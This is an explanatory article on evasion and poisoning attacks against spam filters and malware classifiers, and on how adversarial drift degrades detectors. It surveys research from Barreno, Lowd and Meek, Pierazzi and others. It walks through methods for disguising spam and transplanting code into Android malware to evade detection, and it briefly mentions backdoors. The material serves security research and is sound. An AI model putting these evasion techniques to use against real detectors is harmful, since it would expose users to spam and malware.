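# Evasion attacks on learned detectors, and why signature matching misses adversarial drift

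## How do signatures and learned classifiers decide what is harmful?

In computer security, a detector is a system that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Examples include spam filters, antivirus scanners, phishing filters and intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or computer for break-ins. Some detectors store patterns called signatures and flag every input that matches one. Others use a learned classifier, a model that is trained on labelled examples and gives each new input a score. Many products combine the two.

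In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a harmful input, such as a spam email or a piece of malware, so that a working detector accepts it, but the input still works as intended. Learned detectors were meant to make evasion harder. According to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), experts used to write the rules of intrusion detection systems by hand. Those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to machine learning. Attacks on the learned models soon followed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list two 2004 papers on fooling linear spam filters among the early examples.

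### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it misses. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocks all mail has a perfect detection rate but also blocks every harmless message.

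Even a small false positive rate causes many false alarms when most inputs are harmless. A mail server that receives a million wanted messages a day and wrongly flags 1% of them withholds 10,000. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and report the detection rate at that level. The detection rate also depends on which malware is tested. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark for malware classifiers, supplies features and labels for more than 3.2 million files, along with 14 trained models. Its released detection model flags 94.48% of the malicious files in the test set at a false positive rate of 1%, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). The model does much worse on a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that initially evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners.

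Security applications need both error rates to be very low. Vassilev and colleagues add that trying to meet all these demands together leaves models more open to attack.

### Signatures

The simplest signature is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the whole content of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a scanner can compute the hash of an incoming file and look it up in a list. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, stores each of these signatures as a hash, a file size and a name. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* describes this as the easiest kind of signature to create, but useful only against static malware, because the match fails if a single byte of the file changes. An analyst can make the match slightly less fragile by hashing only one section of a Windows program, or its table of imported functions, so that changes elsewhere in the file do not matter.

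A byte-string signature matches files that contain a specific fragment of the malware. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* describes wildcards that let an analyst allow, say, three to six arbitrary bytes between two fixed pieces, or any of several alternatives at one spot. A phrase signature in a spam filter matches words in a similar way.

Rules join several patterns with logic. In YARA, a language for writing malware rules, a rule has an optional list of patterns (plain text, raw bytes or regular expressions) and a required condition that is either true or false, as VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule* explains. Cisco Talos, a security research group, gives the example of a ClamAV rule for a worm named Godog. The rule requires any one of four fragments plus a fifth, which comes from the code that mails the worm to the first 8,000 contacts in the victim's Outlook address book.

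A good rule can cover more than the file it came from. NIST's glossary entry for *signature* includes a definition under which a signature may identify "known malware and some new variants of known malware". But a rule covers only the variants that its wildcards and alternatives allow. Its output is yes or no, so an input that misses the pattern by one byte gets the same answer as an input that looks nothing like it.

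### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier works on numbers, so each input must first be converted into a list of features, which are numbers that measure its properties. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give several ways to do this for email: mark each word as present or absent, compare how often a word occurs in the message with how often it occurs in ordinary language, or count every run of *n* characters. The classifier can use only the information its features record, so a filter that records only which words are present cannot use their order.

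Take a very small filter of that kind, with six words in its vocabulary:

score = 2.0 × prize + 1.5 × transfer + 1.0 × urgent − 1.5 × regards − 1.2 × meeting − 0.8 × invoice − 1.1

Each word in the formula stands for 1 if the message contains it and for 0 if it does not. The numbers in front are the weights, positive for words that occur mostly in spam and negative for words that occur mostly in ordinary mail. The filter flags any score above 0, which is its threshold. Because of the constant of −1.1, a message with none of the six words goes through. "Urgent prize transfer" scores 1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.1 = 3.4, well over the line. (If the weights came from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting such a model, a score of 3.4 would correspond to an estimated 97% probability of spam, and a score of 0 to 50%.)

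Now put a signature beside it that flags the exact phrase "urgent prize transfer", ignoring capitals.

| Message | Score | Learned filter | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent prize transfer | 3.4 | flags | flags |
| Urgent transfer of your prize | 3.4 | flags | accepts |
| You have won a prize | 0.9 | flags | accepts |
| Your bank transfer has arrived | 0.4 | flags | accepts |
| Urgent: meeting moved to noon | −1.3 | accepts | accepts |
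| See you at lunch | −1.1 | accepts | accepts |

The learned filter catches rewordings that nobody wrote a rule for, because it adds up the evidence from separate words. It also flags the notice from the bank, which may well be genuine. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through. At 0.5, the filter would let the bank's notice through, and at 1.0 it would also let "You have won a prize" through.

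The weights come from training. The defender collects examples, each a pair of an input *x* and a label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and a learning algorithm searches for the function *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is on one example. The term ρ grows with the complexity of *f*, which makes the algorithm less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Barreno and colleagues mention that labels can come from people who sort the training set by hand, or from test systems where one can observe what an input does.

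SpamBayes, a real filter, works in much the same way with a larger vocabulary. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), it gives every token (a word or similar unit) a spam score based on how often the token occurred in spam and in other mail. It combines the token scores into a score for the message, assuming that the tokens are independent of one another. Two thresholds on that score divide messages into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure".

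### The assumption that an opponent breaks

Fitting a model to old mail makes sense only if new mail resembles it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used the statistical term stationarity for this assumption, meaning that future data points have the same distribution as the training set. Under stationarity, low error on a large training set is a reason to expect low error later, as long as the model has not just memorised its examples.

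Signatures have a stricter requirement, which is that the next copy of an attack must contain the exact pattern the analyst recorded. A list of file hashes is close to an extreme case of a learned model that the 2006 paper describes, a lookup table that stores the right answer for every training example and cannot classify any other input.

Stationarity also fails without an opponent. Concept drift is a change over time in a model's input data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. For example, a shop may start running prize draws, so its honest newsletters begin to use the word "prize" often. Label noise is wrong or contradictory labels in the training data, as when an employee files a real invoice under spam.

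An opponent makes the trouble worse in a way that the formal model of Barreno and colleagues brings out well. They treat security as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, and training on a dataset *X* yields a classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*). The attacker chooses a procedure *A*, and this procedure produces the distribution of data that the classifier will then face:

*P* = *A*(*X*, *f*)

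The classifier *f* appears on the right-hand side because the new data depend on the filter. Honest newsletters change independently of spam filters, but an attacker chooses messages that the filter will misclassify. How well the attacker can do this depends on how much they can find out about *X* and *f*. Adversarial drift results when attackers keep responding to whatever detector is in place. The 2010 paper calls the broken stationarity assumption the crux of secure learning. The formula supports this view, because the defender cannot determine what *A* will produce by measuring a detector on past data.

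### Evasion and poisoning

Poisoning is tampering with the data used to train or retrain a detector. Evasion changes the harmful input that a running detector receives and leaves training alone. In both papers, Barreno and colleagues call attacks "causative" if they influence training and "exploratory" if they do not.

They also classify attacks by the damage. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted. An availability attack makes the detector unusable, usually by having it block harmless inputs; an unscrupulous merchant, for instance, might want a rival's customers blocked as intruders. (The 2006 version counted floods of either kind of error as availability attacks.) A further distinction concerns aim: a targeted attack is about one message or a few, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any success in a broad class. These choices are independent, which gives eight classes.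 Huang and colleagues later added privacy attacks, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the detector. Leaving out the matter of aim, the hypothetical spam cases in the 2010 paper look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Send innocent-looking mail with the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam that contains many ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
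| Attacker does not influence training | Reword or disguise the spam | Forge the victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

The first of these cases works because the filter ignores word order. The spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that looks only at single words. If the defender labels the earlier message as harmless and retrains on it, the pitch is more likely to get through. The attack fails if the retraining comes too late, and it works less well for words that are very strong signs of spam.

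Barreno and colleagues report a bound, proved by Kearns and Li in 1993, on how much of the training data a poisoner must control in a standard theoretical model of learning. If the defender wants an error of at most ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the examples can in general prevent it when β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that is a little under 5% of the data. This is a worst-case result, and many practical learning systems fall outside the model.

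Poisoning can also spoil signatures that software writes. Polygraph learned signatures for worms that change their appearance. Newsome and colleagues showed in 2006 that an attacker could put irrelevant features into every sample that such a system trains on. The resulting signature requires those features, so the attacker can then evade it by leaving them out.

Vassilev and colleagues keep the same basic division but use newer names, calling attacks at the training stage poisoning and attacks at the deployment stage evasion. They sort the attacker's goals into availability, integrity and privacy. They are also more specific about what an attacker controls. For example, a spammer may be able to add training examples but cannot choose their labels if a careful person labels the mail. They also describe backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the data during training and,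 after deployment, adds it to the inputs that should get through. Huang and colleagues wrote that the known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, which suggests that evasion is the more common problem for these filters.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge of a detector can work out in advance what it will do. Vassilev and colleagues call this a white-box attack. The attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, including any added defences. For the six-word filter, the attacker would know the formula. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest attacker.

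An attacker with partial (gray-box) knowledge may, for example, know that the filter adds up weights for words but not what the weights are, or may have a collection of mail much like the defender's.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the detector and can at most submit inputs and look at the results. Some detectors return a score and others only a verdict, but either can be enough to evade them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that prior knowledge reduces the work. An attacker with no idea what kind of boundary separates accepted from rejected inputs could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space to map it, whereas one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. The difference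 hardly matters for the six-word filter, which can distinguish only 2⁶ = 64 kinds of message, because an attacker who knew the six words could try them all.

Defenders can keep only some of this secret. Barreno and colleagues follow ordinary security practice in assuming that everybody knows the learning algorithm, but they think hiding the features may be realistic for a system with few installations. If anyone can obtain the detector, attackers can get a copy and test inputs on it before sending them to anyone else, whether the copy contains a learned model or a database of signatures.

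## How does an attacker change an input so that a classifier accepts it?

An attacker with a spam message to deliver has to bring its score down to the filter's threshold without ruining the sales pitch. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem: find the cheapest allowed change that makes the classifier accept the input. In symbols, the attacker looks for a changed input *x*′ that will

minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *s*(*x*′) ≤ τ and *x*′ ∈ Ω

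Here *x* is the original input as a list of features, *c* is the cost function for turning *x* into *x*′, and *s* is the classifier's score. The classifier flags any input that scores above the threshold τ. Ω is the set of feature lists the attacker can reach. For example, a spammer can add almost any word but may be unable to remove the product's name.

The six-word filter described above gives "urgent prize transfer" a score of 3.4, and its threshold is 0. Adding "regards" lowers the score to 1.9, adding "meeting" lowers it to 0.7, and adding "invoice" lowers it to −0.1, so the filter accepts the message. It could now read "Urgent prize transfer. Invoice to follow after our meeting. Regards", which still says what the spammer wants. Two of the three words would not be enough, because even the best pair takes off only 2.7. (The phrase signature would still flag this version, since "urgent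 prize transfer" is intact. The spammer would have to reorder those words as well.)

Adding three words is the cheapest evasion if removing a selling word costs more than twice as much as adding an ordinary one. If every word added or removed cost the same, the spammer would need only two changes, dropping "prize" and adding "regards", which also gives −0.1, but the message would no longer mention a prize.

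### The first attacks on spam filters

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the email filter POPFile, demonstrated such an attack at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report of the method. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. The method needs feedback, because the spammer must know which copies arrived to train the second filter.

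A variant that takes less effort is to collect words that appear near the victim's address on the web. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, reported that around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address counted as purely legitimate, although the technique worked less well than the one with 10,000 messages. He explained that both work because such filters are naive and count a legitimate-looking word in the message's favor wherever it appears.

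In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and payoffs. The classifier is naive Bayes, which works much like the six-word filter. The adversary pays a price *W* for each change and has to solve this problem:

minimise Σ *W*ᵢ subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap

Both sums run over the features that the adversary changes. Δᵢ is how much the change to feature *i* lowers the score, and the gap is the distance between the original score and the threshold, which is 3.4 in the example. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. Finding it is as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves picking the best set of items under a weight limit, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Rounding the scores to whole steps makes the problem manageable,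 and the adversary can make the steps as small as they like.

A spammer disguises a message only if doing so costs less than a successful delivery is worth. Suppose each added word costs 1 unit and a delivery is worth 2. The best word, "regards", lowers the score by 1.5 per unit, so spending 2 units would lower it by at most 3.0. That is too little to get this message accepted, so the spammer gives up. A filter can therefore deter some attacks even when adding enough words would get the message past it.

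Dalvi and colleagues analyzed one move at a time. The defender trains on untouched mail, the spammer responds as well as possible, and the defender adjusts to that response. They did not try to compute an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, because there are far too many possible strategies. They also assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. An attacker with less knowledge has options that depend on the route of attack.

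### Following the gradient

An attacker who knows the model can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. Attacks of this kind often turn the problem around and push the score as low as they can within the allowed changes, by repeating one step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ − α∇*s*(*x*ₖ))

The feature list after *k* steps is *x*ₖ. The gradient ∇*s*(*x*ₖ) measures how steeply the score rises with each feature at that point, so subtracting it moves the input towards a lower score. α sets the step size. The projection Π replaces the result with the nearest point in Ω, which undoes any change the attacker cannot make.

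For the six-word filter, the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose α is 0.5, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the three selling words cannot be changed. The first step sets "regards" to 0.75, "meeting" to 0.6 and "invoice" to 0.4, and the score falls from 3.4 to about 1.2. The second step raises "regards" and "meeting" to 1 and "invoice" to 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.06. The third step raises "invoice" to 1 and brings the score to −0.1. The attack ends up adding the same three words as before, but the points after the first two steps match no real message, because an email cannot contain a fraction of a word.

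Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the usual objective for a classifier with any number of classes. The attacker wants the model to choose a class *t*, and minimises

*f*ₜ(*x*) = max *h*ᵢ(*x*) − *h*ₜ(*x*)

where *h*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well *x* fits class *i* and the maximum runs over all classes except *t*. The attack succeeds when *f*ₜ is negative. An attacker who wants a safety margin continues until it falls below some −κ, and some attacks add a term that keeps the changed input close to known harmless ones.

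A gradient-based attack requires the most knowledge, because the attacker needs both the features and the fitted weights. The model must also have a useful gradient. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, has no useful gradient because a tiny change in a feature usually leaves its output unchanged.

### Querying the detector

An attacker who cannot see the weights can still learn from which inputs the detector accepts. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade a linear classifier with only small changes to the input. Like the six-word filter, a linear classifier adds up weighted features. They assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one flagged and one accepted example. They also assume that the classifier does not change during the attack.

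One algorithm for features that are either present or absent starts from an accepted message and works back towards the one the attacker wants to send. Suppose a spammer's original pitch contains "prize", "transfer" and "urgent", and an ordinary message contains "regards", "meeting" and "invoice" instead. The filter still accepts the ordinary message after the spammer adds the three pitch words, but flags it if the spammer then removes any of the ordinary words. This message differs from the pitch by three words, so the algorithm tries to replace two of those differences with one. The spammer removes "meeting" and "invoice" but also "prize", and the filter accepts the result. The new message differs from the pitch by only two words, since it contains "regards" and lacks "prize". The spammer found it without seeing the filter's scores.

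Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee requires every change to carry the same penalty for the attacker, so it does not cover a spammer who cares more about keeping "prize" than "urgent". The result is stronger for continuous features, because the penalties may differ and the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum total penalty. Against a linear classifier, the attacker can then minimize the penalty by changing only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty, and can estimate the weights by adjusting one feature at a time until the classification changes.

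Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder for an attacker to learn about. Deciding whether a particular word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. The attacker can still find an evasion that is close to the smallest possible change, because this does not require full knowledge of the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled by hand. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker worked mainly with a list of ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

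| Words available | Filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
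| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

Even the worst run needed only 50% more changes than the minimum, well within the theoretical limit. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker could not find a first word that changed the verdict, which happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. The filters were also strict, blocking 10% of the mail that volunteers had labeled legitimate, though those labels were somewhat inconsistent. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more features with large weights, so a few well-chosen words had more effect.

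A spammer whose test account has a sending limit would struggle to send thousands of test messages per evasion. But Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that domain knowledge would reduce the number considerably. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result from linear models to classifiers where either the accepted or the flagged inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. For these classifiers too, the attacker needs only a polynomial number of queries and does not have to map the boundary.

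### Attacking a surrogate

The attacker can also train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the detector, and attack that instead. The attacker knows every weight of the surrogate, so the gradient method works on it without querying the real detector. The attacker then sends the altered input to the real detector and hopes that the evasion transfers.

A message that gets past an attacker's surrogate model may not get past the real filter. For example, a spammer might train a surrogate on their own collection of mail. Both filters give the original pitch a score of 3.4, but the surrogate has different weights, −1.8 for "regards", −1.7 for "meeting" and −0.4 for "invoice". Adding the first two words lowers the surrogate's score to −0.1, but the real filter still gives the message 0.7 and flags it. Adding "invoice" as well lowers the surrogate's score to −0.5 and the real filter's to −0.1,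 so the real filter accepts the message. Lowering the surrogate's score by more than it takes to pass makes up for some of the difference between the two models, but requires more changes.

To build a good surrogate, the attacker needs similar data and a rough idea of what the detector measures. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker with partial knowledge. One knows the features and the learning algorithm but must gather substitute training data, and the other must also guess the algorithm. Even in what they call a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker knows what kind of features the detector uses, such as the structure of a PDF file. They cite a 2018 attack on Windows malware classifiers by Rosenberg and colleagues, which targeted recurrent neural networks and also considered transfer to older kinds of model. Graham-Cumming combined querying with a surrogate by training a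 second filter on the answers of the filter he was attacking.

### The changed object must still work

Much of the research on evasion concerns images, where the attacker's task is simpler in one respect because each pixel can be set separately and any combination of permitted values is still an image. The total change must usually be small, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes. Malware can change a great deal, as long as it still runs. According to the same paper, padding a program with useless sections or system calls lets an attacker alter almost any feature that a detector reads from the file without running it.

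Changing a chosen feature and nothing else is much harder. *Tarallo* (2025), a paper on attacking detectors that examine the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system, notes that some points in feature space correspond to no working program. Pierazzi and colleagues call the general difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. A detector can turn a program into a list of features, but there is usually no way to reverse this process and no gradient that leads from the features back to the code. The attacker therefore has to search the problem space, which is the set of changes that can be made to real programs, for one that has roughly the desired effect.

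Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on that search. One is that the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, for example by adding code without removing any. Another is that the change must preserve what the object does, so malware must still carry out its malicious behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they define equivalent behaviour by a set of tests that both versions must pass.

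The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive preprocessing, the clean-up done before classification. Earlier attacks often failed on one of these points. Grosse and colleagues added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, but a defender could remove unused permissions. Yang and colleagues transplanted code from one part of an app to another, but most of the modified apps broke, on average after ten or more changes.

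Meeting the constraints tends to change features the attacker did not intend to change. If a feature-space attack requires a change δ, the real object is at *x* + δ + η, where η is the side effects. Suppose the spam filter also gave "payment" a positive weight. A believable sentence about an invoice might need that word, and adding the sentence would then lower the score by less than adding "invoice" alone.

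Pierazzi and colleagues derive two theorems from this. The first is that if no allowed change to the features evades the classifier, then no real object does either. The second is that if some allowed change does evade it, then so does some real object, provided the attacker also knows valid changes that can produce any allowed combination of feature values, as with pixels. Software can rarely be changed this freely, so a successful attack in feature space shows only that a real one might exist.

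### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that respects all four constraints. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier based on whether an Android app contains particular permissions, web addresses, strings and other components. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their dataset had about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. The attacker had full knowledge of the model.

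One attack program took working code from harmless Android apps and inserted it into malware. It chose pieces of code containing features that the classifier strongly associated with harmless apps, and estimated in advance what other features each piece would add. The inserted code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but a detector that reads the file without running it still counts the features. To keep the apps plausible, the program let each piece add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

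Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 before any attack, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The program made an evasive version of every detected app it could modify, a 100% success rate against both classifiers that excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. The tool finished without errors on 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting (DREBIN, with just enough changes to cross the threshold) and on 73.3% in the hardest (Sec-SVM, with a large margin). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in the tool rather than a limit of the method, but an attacker using the same program would have had the same failures. Modifying an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

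Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features than plain DREBIN did, but the apps that evaded it were hardly more unusual in their general statistics. One piece of transplanted code adds many features, so the number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

The experiment may overstate the attack's strength in some ways and understate it in others. Running the apps on an emulator confirmed that they installed and started, but did not exercise every function. A detector that monitors an app's behavior as it runs would not register the inserted code. However, because the data was split randomly into training and test sets, the test malware came from the same period as the training examples, which should have made it harder to disguise.

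### Do feature-space results survive?

Recent papers treat the gap between the two spaces as something to test. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses the four constraints as its criteria for attacks on Android detectors, and describes code transplantation as the most established way to meet them. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), the ELSA-RAMD benchmark puts the two kinds of attack in separate tracks, one that changes the feature lists directly and one that modifies the apps themselves. A detector's result on the first track therefore cannot substitute for a result on the second.

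Other researchers still begin in feature space and then try to construct a matching input. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses an approximate inverse mapping to turn changes in the features into changes to an app. *CaFA* (2025), which studies classifiers for tabular data, warns that feature-space attacks often cannot be carried out because the altered features break rules that hold for real data. For instance, the features for a phishing page could include more external links than total links. According to the paper, no known technique produces real attacks across all domains, so researchers have to design them separately for PDFs, malware, phishing pages and so on.

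Although the Android attack succeeded, *Phantomware* (2026) argues formally that the set of working variants that evade a given detector can be empty, in which case no search will succeed. It adds that the number of evasive variants obtained from one piece of malware differs widely between attack methods and is sometimes zero. The spam filter comes close to this situation. If the weight of "invoice" were −0.6 instead of −0.8, all three ordinary words together would leave the score at 0.1, and a spammer who could only add words could not get the message accepted.

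## What makes drift adversarial, and how fast do detectors decay?

Spam, malware and harmless data all change over time, and attackers trying to get past a detector cause only part of that change. The formal definition of drift covers all of it. Let *P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) be the probability that an input arriving at time *t* has features *x* and correct label *y*. There is drift between times *t* and *u* if

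*P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)

This joint distribution is the product of *P*(*x*), which measures how common each kind of input is, and *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the features. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, calls a change in *P*(*x*) alone virtual drift and a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) alone real drift. If both change, the drift is hybrid.

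Suppose a mail server received 50 messages a day containing "prize" in January, and 40 of them were spam. By June, shops have started running prize draws, and the server receives 80 such messages a day, of which 40 are still spam. The share of spam among them has fallen from 80% to 50%, so a filter trained in January now gives the word too much weight, although the spammers did nothing different. (This drift is hybrid, because messages with the word also became more common.)

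The terms are not quite settled. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, call the drift in spam and malware "virtual", arguing that the data change but the concept of a malicious program does not.

### Where the change comes from

Bayes' theorem helps to separate the causes:

*P*(harmful | *x*) = *P*(*x* | harmful) × *P*(harmful) / *P*(*x*)

New kinds of attack and altered versions of old ones change *P*(*x* | harmful), the mix of features among harmful inputs. Changes in harmless data, such as the prize draws, change *P*(*x*). A burst of old, unaltered attacks raises *P*(harmful).

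Each cause of drift harms a detector differently. When a new malware family (a group of programs that share code) appears, the training data contain no examples of it, and the detector may miss all of its members. When an existing family changes, the old examples still help to the extent that its features stay the same. Changes in harmless data tend to cause false alarms. On Android, these changes come from new versions of the platform's programming interface and new habits among app developers. According to the 2026 study, Chow and colleagues attributed the decay of malware classifiers to both new families and changes in existing ones.

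Even when a malware family changes, the change may not be a response to detectors. Singh and colleagues describe three ways a family's bytes change. Its programmers add functions and fix bugs, as they would in any software. A new compiler or library changes the finished file even if nobody has edited the malicious code. Packers, which compress or encrypt a program so that its content appears only when it runs, can automatically produce many different-looking versions. Of the three, only packing is mainly meant to evade detection.

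### The marks of adversarial drift

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) applied the term "adversarial drift" to malware detection. Baqazi's lecture slides about the paper, which have the same title, define it as changes that an attacker designs either to evade the classifier immediately or to make future evasion easier.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give a narrower account with three marks:

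- Only the harmful inputs change.
- The change depends on the deployed model, because attackers learn about that model before they evade it.
- The change is aimed at the model, and it matters only if the model's performance falls.

The two accounts differ on how to treat preparation for later evasion. A spammer who sends innocent-looking mail to corrupt the next round of training is making future evasion easier, which fits the 2013 definition. But the filter may classify that mail correctly when it arrives, so its performance does not fall until after it is retrained.

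No single mark is enough to show that drift is adversarial. When malware gains a new function, only the harmful class changes, but its authors may not have added the function to evade a detector. Harmless senders can also respond to a filter. For example, a shop might drop the word "prize" because its newsletters keep landing in the spam folder.

Two filters show how the drift depends on the model. Spammers had to add three words, "regards", "meeting" and "invoice", to get past the six-word filter, but only the first two to get past the surrogate with different weights. Starting from the same spam, "invoice" would become more common if a company deployed the first filter, but spammers would have no reason to add it if the company deployed the second. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that whoever designs the detector has some control over the drift that follows. They care about this because some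 drift is harder to recover from. The worst case is data nullification, in which attackers imitate harmless inputs so completely that retraining on the same features cannot help.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated such drift. Their attacker starts from one known input and submits variations of it to the classifier, at growing distances from the original. The variations that the classifier accepts become "anchor points". The attacker then blends pairs of anchor points and adds small random changes to produce a varied set of attacks. Because the classifier's outputs determine the anchor points, the drift depends on the classifier by construction.

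### Why shuffled test data hides decay

Researchers often test a classifier by *k*-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data and split it into *k* parts, then test on each part in turn after training on the others. This works well for data that do not change over time, but malware does change, and shuffling lets the classifier train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families in its training data and 40% of malware from other families. If researchers shuffle the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every family appears in both, so the measured detection rate is about 95%. If they instead train on the first nine months of a year and test on the last three, when half the malware belongs to new families, the rate is 67.5%, which is what a customer who installed the detector in October would have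 seen.

*TESSERACT* (2018), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, uses the term time decay for the loss of performance that drift causes, and argues that bias can make experiments on detecting past malware misleading. Using test malware that is newer than the training malware does not remove the bias if the harmless apps come from a different period than the malicious ones. The classifier can then score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. For example, an app that mentions a recently introduced Android function would look harmless only because all the recent apps in the collection were harmless.

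Kantchelian and colleagues argued for time-ordered tests based on two experiments with a malware collection that recorded when each sample appeared. According to Baqazi's slides, they trained support vector machines, a common type of classifier, and kept the false positive rate below 1%. In one experiment, they split the collection in mid-April, with 60,000 malware samples in each period, and calculated performance in two ways. They concluded that evaluations should respect the order in which samples appear and avoid random cross-validation. In the other, they used the most recent samples as a fixed test set and ignored temporal order in training. They reached a similar conclusion about measuring a detector's accuracy.

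A time-ordered test produces a series of results instead of one. *TESSERACT* therefore summarises the series as an area under time (AUT), the average height of the performance curve over the test period:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2

Here *f*(*k*) is the performance in test period *k*, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. Suppose two detectors both start at 0.95 and end at 0.55 over five monthly tests. One scores 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55, for an AUT of 0.86. The other scores 0.95, 0.70, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, for an AUT of 0.66. Comparing only the first and last months would hide this difference. AUT values are comparable only over the same length of time, since most detectors look better over three months than over two years.

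The labels can also leak information from the future. An antivirus company may not recognise a new sample as malware until weeks after it appears, so a detector trained at the time would not have had the correct label. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) compared the methods on one detector. Putting the samples in time order made no visible difference, as the detection rate was 92% at a false positive rate of 1% both with cross-validation and with time-ordered samples. Restricting the training to labels that were available at the time changed the result. A malware sample may be hard to recognise at first but easy once analysts have identified a single copy, and when a test uses later labels, the detector's score benefits from that discovery.

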